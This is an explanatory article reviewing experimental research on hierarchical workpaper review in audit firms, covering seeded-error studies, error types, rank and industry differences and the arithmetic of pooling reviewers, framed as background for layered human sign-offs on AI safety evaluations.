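# Hierarchical review in audit firms: what the experiments show, and what they imply for human sign-offs on AI safety evaluations

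## How does review work in an audit firm, and how do researchers study it?

An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. The audit firm then publishes an opinion on whether the statements are fair, and investors and lenders rely on it. Auditing a large company is too much work for one person, so a team divides it, and someone more senior checks each member's work before the firm signs the opinion. Accounting researchers call this hierarchical review. Since the mid-1980s they have run experiments on it, mostly with practising auditors, to learn which mistakes reviewers catch, which they miss, and how auditors work differently when they expect a review. *Group judgment and decision making in auditing* (Trotman, Bauer and Humphreys, 2015) surveys these experiments, along with others on how audit teams brainstorm about fraud and consult colleagues.

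Companies that develop AI models face a version of the same problem. Before a release, their staff run AI safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards work. Several people or bodies then approve the results in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones approved. Audit firms have relied on this process, called layered sign-off, for much longer.

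### One workpaper, from staff auditor to second partner

A company can make itself look healthier than it is by leaving unpaid bills out of its books. To catch this, auditors run a search for unrecorded liabilities. They list the payments the company made shortly after its financial year ended, pull the invoices, and see whether the goods or services arrived before the year closed. If they did, the debt belongs in the old year's accounts, and the auditor checks whether the company recorded it there. Firms usually give this test to entry-level staff.

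*Coaching Today's Auditors* uses a fictional search of this kind in an experiment. In the case file, a staff auditor named Sam tests payments at the construction division of a manufacturer, Madison, Inc. Sam concludes that the company has understated its unpaid bills by $194,318. This exceeds the $150,000 of error the audit team was willing to tolerate, so Sam adds it to a list of differences that the client has not corrected.

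Sam is the preparer, and the write-up is a workpaper, the written record of the work done, the evidence found and the conclusion reached. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Auditors meet this requirement by signing off, meaning that a named person records approval of a piece of work, and Sam is the first to do so.

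The workpaper then goes to a reviewer, typically the senior who runs the team's daily work. *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (Ballou, 1996) describes this first review as detailed and later reviews as more general. By signing off, the reviewer confirms that Sam's procedures were sufficient and followed the audit program, the approved list of steps for the engagement. The workpaper should then withstand scrutiny by a partner, an outside reviewer or a court.

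A senior who is not satisfied writes review notes, which are questions or instructions that the preparer has to answer. One reviewer of the Madison file asked Sam to find out when a supplier's goods had arrived, because the shipping terms determined which year the bill belonged to. Another wrote, "Please vouch documentation more carefully. I found at least 3 mistakes", then referred Sam to details further down and asked to hear when Sam had redone the work. Two former audit managers rated the comments for the researchers and judged that the first reviewer had put much more effort into developing Sam than the second.

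The manager and the engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit, review the work after the senior. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, a reviewer must evaluate whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The engagement partner can delegate much of this review but remains responsible for it. The partner must also personally read enough of the file to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the firm's opinion. In the Madison case, the partner would probably examine the $194,318 closely but might never open the invoices behind it.

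The last check comes from a second partner, the engagement quality reviewer, who works outside the team and may come from another firm. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* (amendments to four of its paragraphs take effect on December 15, 2026) generally bars from this role anyone who led either of the two previous audits of the same company. The reviewer talks to the team, reads selected documents and evaluates the team's significant judgments, including what it decided about misstatements the client left uncorrected. Sam's search would most likely reach the second partner as a single line in that list. The firm may not let the client use the audit report until the second partner approves. The second partner may approve only if they know of no significant deficiency in the audit, which is a weaker condition than having established that there is none. PCAOB staff found in *Engagement Quality Review* that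 these reviewers spend more hours on average than they did before the standard, but that the increase is very small beside the total hours of an audit.

The rule that more experienced auditors review the work of less experienced ones also applies outside the United States and private firms. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *3071 Review of audit work and documentation* sets it for government auditors, who must complete the detailed reviews before the date of the report. There is less agreement on how seniors and managers should divide the review. Professional guidance has told seniors to concentrate on numerical errors and managers on errors of reasoning, but Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, noted that surveys of practice commonly found reviewers at both levels looking for all types of error.

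Later reviewers can also rely on earlier ones, and in one situation under the rules they should consider doing so. In some international audits, the lead firm supervises a second firm, which supervises a third. The PCAOB says the lead firm should take the second firm's review into account when it decides how much, "if any", of the third firm's work to review itself.

### What review is for

In Ballou's account, a reviewer does more than catch errors. The reviewer checks that the workpaper is legible and adds up, that its parts agree with one another, and that it fits with what the team found elsewhere in the audit. The reviewer must also judge whether the client and the preparer knew what they were talking about and were reporting truthfully. Much of this helps make the file defensible, since a regulator or a court may one day read it without Sam there to explain.

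Firms also use review to train and evaluate their staff. A former senior manager at a Big Four firm, who rated review notes for *Coaching Today's Auditors*, ranked verifying that the work meets the standards as the first purpose of review, developing less experienced auditors as the second, and evaluating their performance as the third. Preparers therefore have a personal stake in what the reviewer thinks of the workpaper, and some shape it to make a good impression. Researchers call this stylization.

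The best evidence on what reviewers ask for in practice comes from Roebuck and Trotman (1992), who collected notes from real audits. *Perspectives about audit review notes*, by Kindy and Udeh, reports that the sample contained more than 3,000 notes from 28 engagements, which Roebuck and Trotman sorted into ten broad categories. The categories include requests for more audit work, further explanation and better documentation, as well as possible adjustments to the accounts and advice on how to approach the audit. Some notes require the preparer to do more auditing, while others concern only what the preparer has written down. These two kinds can overlap, because a request to explain a number can reveal that nobody tested it.

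Kindy and Udeh surveyed 56 American auditors about the review notes they had received over their careers. Thirty-five reported notes about the reviewer's own preferences for how a workpaper should look or read, more than reported any other kind. The fewest reported notes correcting errors such as faulty formulas. The online panel was small and answered from memory, and the survey counted how many auditors had ever received each kind of note, not how many notes of each kind reviewers write.

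Review takes up a lot of expensive time. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, put it at more than 50% of an audit manager's working hours. *Coaching Today's Auditors*, drawing on studies from 2005 and 2018, gives a figure of up to 30% for audit supervisors, a broader group that includes seniors. About a fifth of that review time goes to coaching, which is at most about 6% of a supervisor's working hours. The 50% and 30% figures cover different ranks as well as different years, so the gap between them doesn't show that review time has declined.

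### Why real audits cannot show how good review is

Researchers can't tell how well reviewers catch errors by counting the ones caught in a firm's finished files, because nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. If a senior wrote forty notes on one file and five on another, the first file may have had a more careful reviewer or a worse preparer. A file with no notes may have had no errors, or the reviewer may not have read it.

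Researchers also have no comparable set of unreviewed audits to study, because professional standards require review on every engagement. Preparers know that someone will read their work, so even the errors in a first draft differ from those they would have made without a reviewer. Review notes are also scarce. Ballou reports that firms destroyed them at the end of the audit for fear of liability, which makes the Roebuck and Trotman collection unusual.

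Field research can still answer other questions. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, studied review in the public sector and found that review hours varied with the reviewer's personal style as well as with company size and time pressure. Hours measure how much reviewing is done, but not how well it works. Regulators' inspection reports show that some errors survive review, but they cannot show what share, because the errors that reviewers caught are no longer in the file.

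Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, used errors in published audit reports as a possible sign of careless review, since several layers of reviewers read each report. The errors included wrong dates, misspellings and missing required wording. Across 1,875 yearly reports from 1,148 companies, reports with such errors were more often followed by small corrections to the same accounts. The study found no such link with revisions and restatements, which are more serious corrections. These errors give some evidence of how attentive the reviewers were, but they don't show how many misstated liabilities the reviewers missed.

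### The seeded-error experiment

Researchers get around the missing count by writing a case file and planting a known number of mistakes in it, called seeded errors. The file contains a description of a fictional client, a completed workpaper and the supporting documents. Usually some auditors try out the material first to check that it is realistic and clear.

The Madison file contained three errors. Sam had swapped the invoice details of two items in the sample, had failed to notice that one expense belonged partly to the following year, and had left out a payment large enough to require testing. At a training session at an international audit firm, 132 seniors reviewed the file. They had 33 months of audit experience on average, and nearly all had reviewed workpapers before.

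Every senior saw the same workpaper, but the description of Sam varied. Sam worked either in the senior's own office or in another country, and was either likely or unlikely to return to the same client the next year. The researchers randomly assigned each senior one of the four descriptions. This spreads careful and careless reviewers roughly evenly across the groups, so if one group does clearly better, the likely cause is the detail the researchers changed.

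This protection covers only what the researchers assign. In the same experiment, seniors whose notes did more to coach Sam also found more of the seeded errors and took longer over the review. The researchers concluded that training staff and catching errors support each other, and a statistical test of the reverse direction, from finding errors to coaching, was not significant. But the researchers did not assign seniors to coach, so conscientious seniors may simply have done more of both.

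The participants write review notes as they would at work, and the researchers compare the notes with the list of seeded errors. The researchers must choose what counts as finding an error. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, followed earlier practice and gave credit if a reviewer commented on an error and asked for more work, a discussion with the preparer or advice from a superior. An error counted as missed only if the reviewer wrote nothing about it or noted that the workpaper looked fine. This rule is generous, because reviewers can get credit for querying the right number without knowing what is wrong with it. It is also fairly realistic, because in a real audit the preparer would go back and check the number after such a query.

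Under a generous scoring rule, a reviewer who queried every line would get credit for finding every error. Some researchers therefore also count false alarms, which are notes that object to something correct. A reviewer who catches six errors with two false alarms is more useful than one who catches the same six with thirty, because each false alarm takes up the preparer's time and makes the team take notes less seriously. In the Madison experiment, the score was only the number of seeded errors found, from zero to three.

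Results depend heavily on who takes part. Carrasco's reviewers were master's students in accounting, with about seven weeks of audit experience on average. Their file held eight seeded errors, and the average number found ranged from 0.68 to 1.57 across the experimental conditions. Scores this close to zero leave little room for one group to do worse than another. Practising auditors do better, but Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), summarising earlier experiments in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, reported that reviewers rarely detect more than 50% of the seeded errors, even in case files much simpler than a real audit.

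### Kinds of error

Most studies sort errors by type, because an overall detection rate can hide differences between types. A mechanical error is one visible on the page. In the definition Gold and colleagues use, it is a wrong computation or a number copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file, and spotting it takes little or no judgment. One of Carrasco's examples is a proposed correction to the accounts with its debit and credit sides reversed.

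A conceptual error is a mistake of reasoning in which the auditor misapplies a procedure or misreads its results, and so doesn't do further work that the situation called for. In Carrasco's file, the preparer checks what the client paid for some commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, but signs off the step about current market value without checking what the paper was worth at the end of the year. Every figure on the page can be right, so a reviewer will see the problem only by asking what the test was supposed to establish.

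Some researchers single out conclusion errors, where the preparer's final judgment does not follow from the evidence. Ballou studied a situation that can lead to them, in which an account changes unexpectedly, the client offers an innocent explanation, and the preparer accepts it without ruling out a misstatement. If the account is misstated, the preparer's conclusion is wrong. This would count as a conceptual error under Gold and colleagues' definition.

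Documentation errors are gaps in the record of the work, though the work itself may be sound. For example, one workpaper in Carrasco's file lacks the preparer's sign-off. Carrasco classes this error as mechanical, since anyone can see that the sign-off is missing.

The labels vary from study to study. Kindy and Udeh point out that Ballou, in a later article (2001), divided review notes into evidence-oriented and documentation-oriented ones, while Lambert and Agoglia (2011) called them conclusion-focused and documentation-focused. These labels describe review notes and do not correspond exactly to types of error. Some errors also fit both of the basic types, mechanical and conceptual. Sam's omission of the payment from the sample looks mechanical, because anyone can compare a list of payments with a threshold, but Sam also misapplied a procedure, which Gold and colleagues define as a conceptual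 error. When two experiments report different detection rates for the same type of error, some of the difference may come from how the researchers classified the errors.

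## Does a reviewed judgment beat an unreviewed one?

The two experiments that founded this research, both from 1985, compared the judgments auditors made alone with those they made after a manager's review. Neither experiment used seeded errors. The researchers also had pairs of seniors work on the same cases together. Review improved the judgments, but no more than working in pairs did, which raised the question of what a manager contributes that a second senior would not.

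### The 1985 experiments

Trotman and Yetton (1985), in *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments*, asked audit seniors and managers to evaluate a company's payroll controls. Controls are a company's own safeguards, such as a rule that whoever adds employees to the payroll can't also issue the paychecks. Auditors who judge the controls strong can check fewer individual payments, so an auditor who overrates them may check too few.

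In *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997), each participant first made 15 evaluations alone. The researchers then assigned participants to groups at random and let them keep a copy of their first answers. In some groups a manager reviewed a senior's judgments, and in others two seniors worked out a joint answer.

These evaluations had no known correct answers, so Trotman and Yetton measured consensus, meaning how closely the judgments agreed. If one qualified auditor rates a set of controls as strong and another rates them as weak, at least one of them is wrong. Manager review brought the judgments closer together, but no closer than those of the paired seniors.

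Auditors can agree on a wrong answer, so Trotman (1985), in *The Review Process and the Accuracy of Auditor Judgments*, measured accuracy directly. The auditors estimated the dollar error to expect in a client's inventory and the hours of audit work it required. As Bonner (1994) explains, Trotman chose a hard task because earlier research had shown that complexity makes people err in the same direction, and Trotman wanted to know whether review or group work would correct this. Reviewed estimates were more accurate than unreviewed ones, but again no more accurate than those of two seniors working together.

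Chung takes one objection to this design from Iselin (1991). The same auditors answered first alone and then in groups, so they may have improved simply because they were doing the task a second time. This weakens the finding that review beats no review. It matters less for the comparison between managers and paired seniors, because both had a second attempt. However, failing to find a difference between those two groups does not prove that there is none.

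### What two opinions achieve without any discussion

Combining two people's judgments usually improves them even if the two never meet. To separate this effect from anything a reviewer or a discussion adds, researchers compare real teams with composite groups, which statistically pool the answers of people who worked separately, most simply by averaging. A real team has to beat the composite before researchers can attribute the improvement to interaction between its members.

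How much averaging helps depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose two auditors estimate the error in a client's inventory, in thousands of dollars. Both tend to guess too high by the same amount, their shared bias b, perhaps because they learned the same method. Each auditor's estimates also scatter around that tendency with a standard deviation of s. The correlation r measures how closely the two auditors' scatter moves together, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical.

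A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth. For one auditor it is b² + s². For the average of two auditors it is

b² + s²(1 + r)/2.

The bias term stays the same, because averaging two estimates that are both 5 too high gives an estimate that is 5 too high. The scatter term shrinks because one auditor's high guess sometimes offsets the other's low one. The variance of the averaged scatter is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, which simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2. With b = 5 and s = 10, the results are:

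| Auditors averaged | Correlation r | Squared bias | Remaining scatter | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Two | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Two | 0.6 | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| Unlimited number | 0.6 | 25 | 60 | 85 |

Averaging therefore removes noise but not shared bias, and correlation between the auditors' errors removes much of the gain. The last row comes from extending the formula to any number of auditors. The error never falls below b² + rs², so the average of an unlimited number of auditors whose errors correlate at 0.6 would have a larger error than the average of two whose errors are independent.

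Consensus measures only how closely judgments agree, so it can rise while the judgments stay as biased as before. Combining two opinions also tends to raise it. The smaller spread in Trotman and Yetton's reviewed judgments is therefore weak evidence that the managers noticed anything the seniors had missed.

Trotman, Yetton and Zimmer (1983), in *Individual and Group Judgments of Internal Control-Systems*, had already compared real groups with composites, using students and a similar payroll task. Once they allowed for the effect of pooling, groups that discussed the task did no better than composites. They saw "no justification for the introduction of group judgments to replace individual judgments", since combining independent judgments would be enough. In Chung's account, Trotman and Yetton got the same result with practising auditors.

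On the inventory task, however, Trotman's groups beat the composites. Chung suggests that the payroll evaluations were too well understood and structured for a group's best member to stand out. The formula is consistent with this. If auditors share little bias, averaging achieves most of the possible improvement, but on a harder task it leaves a shared bias that discussion might correct. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how they measured performance, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

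### Is a manager worth the cost?

If a second senior improves a judgment as much as a more expensive manager does, a firm that uses the manager seems to be paying extra for rank. On simple tasks, the two seniors might not need to meet.

The saving depends on hours as well as pay. If a test takes a senior ten hours, and a manager paid twice as much per hour can review it in two, the review costs as much as four hours of a senior's time, while having a second senior repeat the test costs ten. Having a second senior spend two hours only reading the finished workpaper would be cheaper still. But the paired seniors in the 1985 experiments had each worked through the case before they conferred, so their results don't show that a senior reading a colleague's workpaper would do as well.

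The experiments also measured only the quality of particular judgments. An estimate of inventory error would not show whether review served its other purposes, such as training staff. And a manager may be better than a senior at finding some mistakes and worse at others, as Ramsay (1994) later found when comparing the two ranks on conceptual and mechanical errors.

Managers can also overrule seniors, so the outcome of a review need not resemble an average. Einhorn and colleagues (1977), whose work Chung summarises, modelled groups that pick one member's answer at random, average everyone's answers, adopt their best member's answer, or try to follow their best member but sometimes pick the wrong person.

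Following the best member is better than averaging only if that person is much better than the others. A manager with a bias of 3 and the same scatter of 10 as the senior in the earlier example has a mean squared error of 109, slightly better than the senior's 125. But if their scatter is independent, the average of their judgments has an error of only 66, so always overruling the senior would be worse than averaging. If the manager instead has a bias of 1 and a scatter of 5, the manager's error is 26 and the average's is about 40, so overruling is better.

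Groups don't reliably identify their best member. Chung reports that the auditors in Trotman's inventory experiment did and the accounting students in the 1983 study did not, while a study outside auditing found groups only slightly better than chance. An audit firm uses rank to decide whose judgment will prevail before anyone has seen the case. This works well when managers know much more than seniors about the question, and poorly otherwise.

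How a team communicates also affects how independent the senior person's judgment stays. Kent, Arnold and Schmee (2003), in *The Effect of "Team" versus "Group" Audit Format Characteristics on Risk Assessments*, studied 31 groups from small American audit firms. Each had a partner, a manager, a senior and a staff auditor who already knew one another. They read three cases, on account classification, bad debts and inventory value, and for each stated how confident they would need to be in the client's figure before signing off without further work.

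Some groups then discussed the cases until they agreed. Others exchanged written answers and reasons without having to agree, which is closer to traditional workpaper review. Partners' final answers moved more towards their staff's appetite for risk after discussion than after written exchange. Written review may therefore leave the reviewer's errors less correlated with the preparer's, but it gives the reviewer less chance to learn from the preparer. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which effect matters more.

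### Evidence against the first conclusion

A reviewer can improve on an average by reducing the bias itself, which requires thinking about the case differently from the preparer. Ballou notes research finding that preparers look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Libby and Trotman (1993), in *The review process as a control for differential recall of evidence*, tested whether reviewers correct for this. Reviewers who evaluated the information behind a preparer's conclusion later recalled more of the contradicting evidence than of the supporting evidence.

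If preparers lean towards their conclusion and reviewers lean against it, their biases can cancel. In the pooling example, a preparer who is 5 too high and a reviewer who is 5 too low have an average bias of zero. If their scatter is independent, the mean squared error is 50, compared with 75 when both are 5 too high. However, Libby and Trotman measured recall, and a reviewer who remembers the contrary evidence still has to judge how much it matters.

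Reviewers can also think of explanations that the preparer did not consider. Suppose a client's profit margin rises unexpectedly and the client says it raised its prices. The preparer may check the price list, find that prices rose, and stop there. But the client may also have overstated its closing inventory or left out some purchases, either of which would raise the margin too. Ismail and Trotman (1995), in *The impact of the review process in hypothesis generation tasks*, found that review increased the number of plausible explanations auditors produced for a change of this kind.

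Reviewers who know enough to think of alternative explanations may not do so. Ballou tested this with reviewers from two international firms who specialised in financial services. They reviewed a workpaper in which the preparer had accepted a client's innocent explanation for an unexpected change. Some reviewers received a decision aid designed to help them recall what they knew about evaluating such a test, and they were less likely to wrongly accept the explanation. Those told to write review notes were more likely to wrongly accept it. For reviewers who had both, the two effects offset each other.

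Ballou suggests that the reason is limited attention. Reviewers already have many things to check, and writing notes adds to the load. This would explain why reviewers who know enough to spot a missing explanation sometimes miss it, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not observe attention directly.

Looking for reasons to disagree can also make judgments less accurate. In one of Chung's experiments, auditors made a judgment about an inventory balance and then had to explain why it might be wrong before giving a final answer. Those whose first judgment was inaccurate became more accurate, but those who had been right became less accurate. These auditors were questioning their own judgments, not reviewing someone else's. If the result carries over to reviewers, critical review helps most where first judgments are often wrong and does some harm where they are usually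 right.

### The order of the evidence

Auditors collect evidence piece by piece, and the order can affect their conclusions. A recency effect is giving too much weight to the latest evidence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) draws on a model by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn, in which people start from their current belief and adjust it with each new piece of evidence.

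In a simple version of the model, an auditor begins 50% confident that an account is correct. Good news closes 40% of the gap between the auditor's confidence and 100%, and bad news closes 40% of the gap between it and zero. If the good news comes first, confidence goes from 50% to 70% and then to 42%. If the bad news comes first, it goes from 50% to 30% and then to 58%. The order therefore determines whether the auditor ends up thinking the account is probably correct or probably wrong. When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts that the order makes no difference.

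A reviewer might be able to correct a recency effect, since the whole file is already there to read. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, tested whether experience protects auditors from recency effects and whether it helps reviewers deal with recency in a subordinate's judgment. More experienced auditors showed less recency in their own judgments, but there was only weak evidence that experience made a difference in review. A firm therefore has better grounds for assigning a judgment with mixed evidence to an experienced auditor than for relying on an experienced reviewer to correct it.

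Group discussion may deal with recency more effectively. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) studied experienced auditors judging whether a company could stay in business. It found a recency effect when individuals made the judgment, but the effect was no longer important when groups did. This is another case in which group work can provide some of the benefits firms expect from review.

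### What reviewers remember

Reviewers compare workpapers that they often read hours or days apart. A manager who reads about slow-moving inventory on Monday may need to remember it on Tuesday, when another workpaper refers to strong sales of the same product. In *The effects of audit risk and information importance on auditor memory*, Sprinkle and Tubbs (1998) had auditors review the workpapers for two accounts. Twenty-four hours later, the auditors had to recognise which items had been in the workpapers and state how willing they would be to rely on their memory of each.

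The reviewers remembered the riskier account, and the more important items within an account, more accurately. They were also less willing to rely on memory for important items, but the account's risk did not affect this. They were more likely to look back at the workpapers where their memory was poorer, especially for important items. Reviewers thus seem to focus their attention and rechecking where a lapse would do the most damage, but this depends on their recognising what is important when they first read it.

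Discussion affects memory too. Chung describes an experiment by Johnson (1994) in which auditors reviewed a set of workpapers and took a memory test an hour or a day later. Those who had help from colleagues recalled more and made fewer mistakes, but they were also overconfident.

Reviewers still start out knowing less about the details than the person who did the work. Kopp and Bierstaker (2006), in *Auditors' memory of internal control information*, compared audit seniors who filled in a questionnaire about a company's controls with seniors who reviewed one someone else had completed. The seniors who filled it in remembered significantly more about both the strengths and the weaknesses of the controls, and their risk assessments were comparable to those of managers in the same firm.

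## Which errors do reviewers at each rank catch?

The 1985 experiments left open what a manager adds to a review that a second senior would not. In *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, Ramsay (1994) found that managers caught more of the conceptual errors and seniors caught more of the mechanical ones. If the same held for the Madison file, a senior would be more likely to notice that Sam had swapped the details of two invoices, while a manager would be more likely to ask whether Sam's sample could have revealed a large unpaid bill.

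Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, made the same comparison one rank lower, at a time when audit firms were starting to include staff auditors in the review process. Seniors were more accurate at identifying conceptual errors, and staff auditors at identifying mechanical ones. Together with Ramsay's results, this suggests that reviews become more conceptual as auditors rise from staff to senior to manager.

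A reviewer can find more mechanical errors than a senior and still miss many of them. Reviewers in these experiments rarely find more than half of the seeded errors, and beginners can do far worse. Carrasco reports results for 67 accounting students who reviewed a file with five mechanical and three conceptual errors. On average they found about half an error of each type, or 10% of the mechanical errors and 17% of the conceptual ones.

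Carrasco's students thus found a smaller share of the mechanical errors, the supposedly easier type. This doesn't contradict the pattern across ranks, because no seniors or managers reviewed the same file, and the errors varied in how hard they were to see. One mechanical error was that the client's portfolio contained securities other than S&P 500 shares and AA-rated debt, which takes more work to notice than a missing signature. Knowing that an error is mechanical doesn't help much in predicting how many reviewers will catch it.

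The scoring may also exaggerate the differences between ranks, because a manager who notices a missing cross-reference but considers it too trivial to mention scores the same as one who never noticed it.

### Why the ranks differ

Researchers had usually explained the pattern by how auditors organise their knowledge. They proposed that managers, unlike junior auditors, have learned to group errors by what they mean for the audit, so the two look for different things on the same page. Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, pointed out that nobody had tested this explanation, and examined how managers, seniors and staff auditors structured their knowledge of workpaper errors. The structure differed by rank, and the differences were linked to how well auditors found conceptual errors, but not mechanical ones.

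The usual explanation therefore covers only half of the pattern. Something else must help junior auditors catch mechanical errors, and recent practice is an obvious candidate. A staff auditor who spent last week copying figures from brokers' statements into a schedule knows where copying mistakes happen, while a manager may not have done this work for years.

Carrasco tested a version of this idea because large audit firms had begun sending basic work to service centres, often abroad. Firm representatives expected the centres' share of American audit hours to grow from about 5% in 2011 to between 8% and 10%. New auditors at the main office would then review work they had never done themselves.

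All the students began with the investments of a fictional company, using documents that contained no errors. Half of them carried out the audit steps, and the other half reviewed the same steps already completed. Everyone then reviewed the file of a second company, which held the eight seeded errors. Carrasco also varied whether the students worked alone or in a room with a woman playing an audit manager, who was busy with another task and, as they knew, would not review their work. The average numbers of errors found were:

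| First task | Manager in the room | Mechanical errors found (of 5) | Conceptual errors found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the work | No | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewed the work | Yes | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Prepared the work | No | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepared the work | Yes | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Students who had prepared similar work found more mechanical errors, but only when the manager was in the room. Those who had prepared similar work but reviewed alone did slightly worse than those who had only reviewed. Neither preparing nor the manager's presence had a significant effect on conceptual errors. Drawing on social psychology, Carrasco argues that people associate the presence of others with being judged, so they concentrate harder, which helps most on a familiar task.

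The best group found only 23% of the mechanical errors, and it had just 14 members. The experiment is some evidence that practice helps people find mechanical errors, but weak evidence about working auditors, who practice for months or years rather than in a single exercise.

Experience also matters within a rank. Among the 132 seniors who reviewed the Madison file in *Coaching Today's Auditors*, general audit experience and experience with that task were both associated with how many errors a reviewer found, but neither affected how much the reviewer coached Sam. Rank is therefore partly a stand-in for experience, and a firm that knows which seniors have done a test many times has better information than one that knows only their job title.

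Researchers can't assign rank at random. Firms choose whom to promote, and if they favour people who reason well about evidence, the managers may have been better at catching conceptual errors when they were still seniors. The comparisons therefore show which errors people at each rank find, but not whether promotion or experience is the reason.

### What a mixed pair gains

Two reviewers who notice different errors should find more together than two who notice the same ones. Harding and Trotman tested this with composite groups and found that pairs of one staff auditor and one senior outperformed both pairs of seniors and pairs of staff auditors.

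Researchers don't have to average two reviewers' lists of errors, as they do with estimates. They can simply add the lists together, so the pair misses an error only if both members miss it. (The false alarms add up too.)

The following illustration uses invented rates. Suppose a senior catches 60% of mechanical errors and 40% of conceptual ones, and a manager does the reverse. Suppose also that they review independently, so that whether one catches an error tells us nothing about whether the other will. The senior misses 40% of the mechanical errors and the manager misses 60% of those, which leaves 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The same calculation for other arrangements gives:

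| Reviewers | Mechanical errors missed | Conceptual errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| One senior | 40% | 60% |
| One manager | 60% | 40% |
| Two seniors | 16% | 36% |
| Two managers | 36% | 16% |
| A senior and a manager | 24% | 24% |

Adding a second reviewer of any rank greatly reduces the number of errors missed, but mixing the ranks reduces the total only slightly further. In a file with equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors, two seniors miss 26% of all errors and a mixed pair misses 24%. If more than 60% of the errors are mechanical, two seniors miss fewer than the mixed pair. The main advantage of the mixed pair is that it misses fewer conceptual errors, which may be the ones that lead to a wrong audit opinion.

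The gain depends on how much the ranks differ in which errors they miss. If a senior misses a share x of the mechanical errors and y of the conceptual ones, and a manager misses y of the mechanical errors and x of the conceptual ones, the mixed pair misses xy of each type. With equal numbers of each type, two seniors miss (x² + y²)/2 on average, which is (x − y)²/2 more than the mixed pair. That difference is the 2 percentage points above when x and y are 0.4 and 0.6, and 18 points when they are 0.2 and 0.8. Because the gain grows with the square of the difference between x and y, mixing ranks helps very little when the ranks miss similar errors.

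Assuming that the reviewers miss errors independently overstates how many they catch together, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the conceptual errors are easy and half are hard. The senior catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the manager catches 90% and 30%. Their overall rates are still 40% and 60%, but together they miss 3% of the easy errors and 63% of the hard ones, or 33% overall rather than the 24% expected under independence.

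### Should each rank look only for its own kind of error?

These results seem to support the professional guidance that seniors should concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. Bamber and Ramsay tested that guidance in 1997 by having 35 managers and 39 seniors from one accounting firm review a realistic set of workpapers. Half did specialised reviews, looking only for the type of error assigned to their rank, while the other half looked for both types.

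The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. Bamber and Ramsay also found that seniors' and managers' reviews were more effective combined than either rank's alone. The experiment therefore supports having two levels of review, but is evidence against assigning each level different errors to look for.

Specialisation did not save time either. Bamber and Ramsay's 2000 paper on efficiency also used 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm, so it is probably a further analysis of the same experiment, not a replication. In their summary, they reported that specialised reviewers at both ranks took longer on average and had a higher error rate. They advised firms to be cautious about introducing specialised review and to have both ranks look for everything.

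Part of the problem is that if the senior looks only for mechanical errors and the manager only for conceptual ones, each error gets one reader instead of two. At the rates assumed above, the pair would miss 40% of each type, compared with 24% when both look for everything. To make up for the lost second reading, specialising would have to raise each reviewer's detection rate on their own type from 60% to 76%. The experiment found lower accuracy with specialisation, not the gain a firm might hope for from narrower attention.

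One possible reason narrowing the task made individual reviewers worse is that a reviewer has to understand a mistake before knowing which type it is, and noticing one type can lead to the other. A total that doesn't match the ledger may be a copying error, or it may be the first sign that the preparer tested the wrong set of invoices. A manager told to ignore arithmetic loses that clue. The slower reviews fit this explanation, since reviewers who merely skipped half of the job should have finished sooner.

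Unfamiliarity could also explain both results. In practice, reviewers at both ranks commonly look for everything, so the specialised group may have been following an unfamiliar routine. If so, training might improve specialised review, but a single session would not show that improvement. Bamber and Ramsay concluded only that specialisation "will not automatically improve review effectiveness". A preparer who stylizes workpapers to suit the reviewer's rank would also find a specialised reviewer more predictable.

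### Specialists in an industry

Large audit firms also specialise by industry, so the same people might audit banks year after year. This kind of specialisation has a much better record. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) studied seniors and managers working inside and outside their industry, and compared real teams with composite groups.

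When the auditors worked within their own industry, they followed Ramsay's pattern. In the composite groups, seniors found more mechanical errors, managers found more conceptual ones, and each rank found errors the other missed. Outside their industry, the auditors were not effective at detecting errors, and the pattern did not hold. A manager's ability to catch conceptual errors therefore seems to depend on knowing the business under audit. Someone who has seen many banks' loan files may recognize a sensible test for bad loans, but that knowledge is little help with a hospital's accounts.

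Gold and colleagues report that the industry specialists in this experiment detected 75% of the errors common in their industry. This is well above the usual ceiling of about 50%, but these were the errors the reviewers were most likely to have seen before. Gold and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that overall detection falls below 50% when the case is more realistic.

Real teams did worse than the composite groups, which is less encouraging for layered sign-off. Even inside their industry, they found fewer mechanical errors, though about as many conceptual ones. Outside it, they found fewer of both. Teams reviewing in sequence therefore missed some errors that the same kinds of people caught when working separately.

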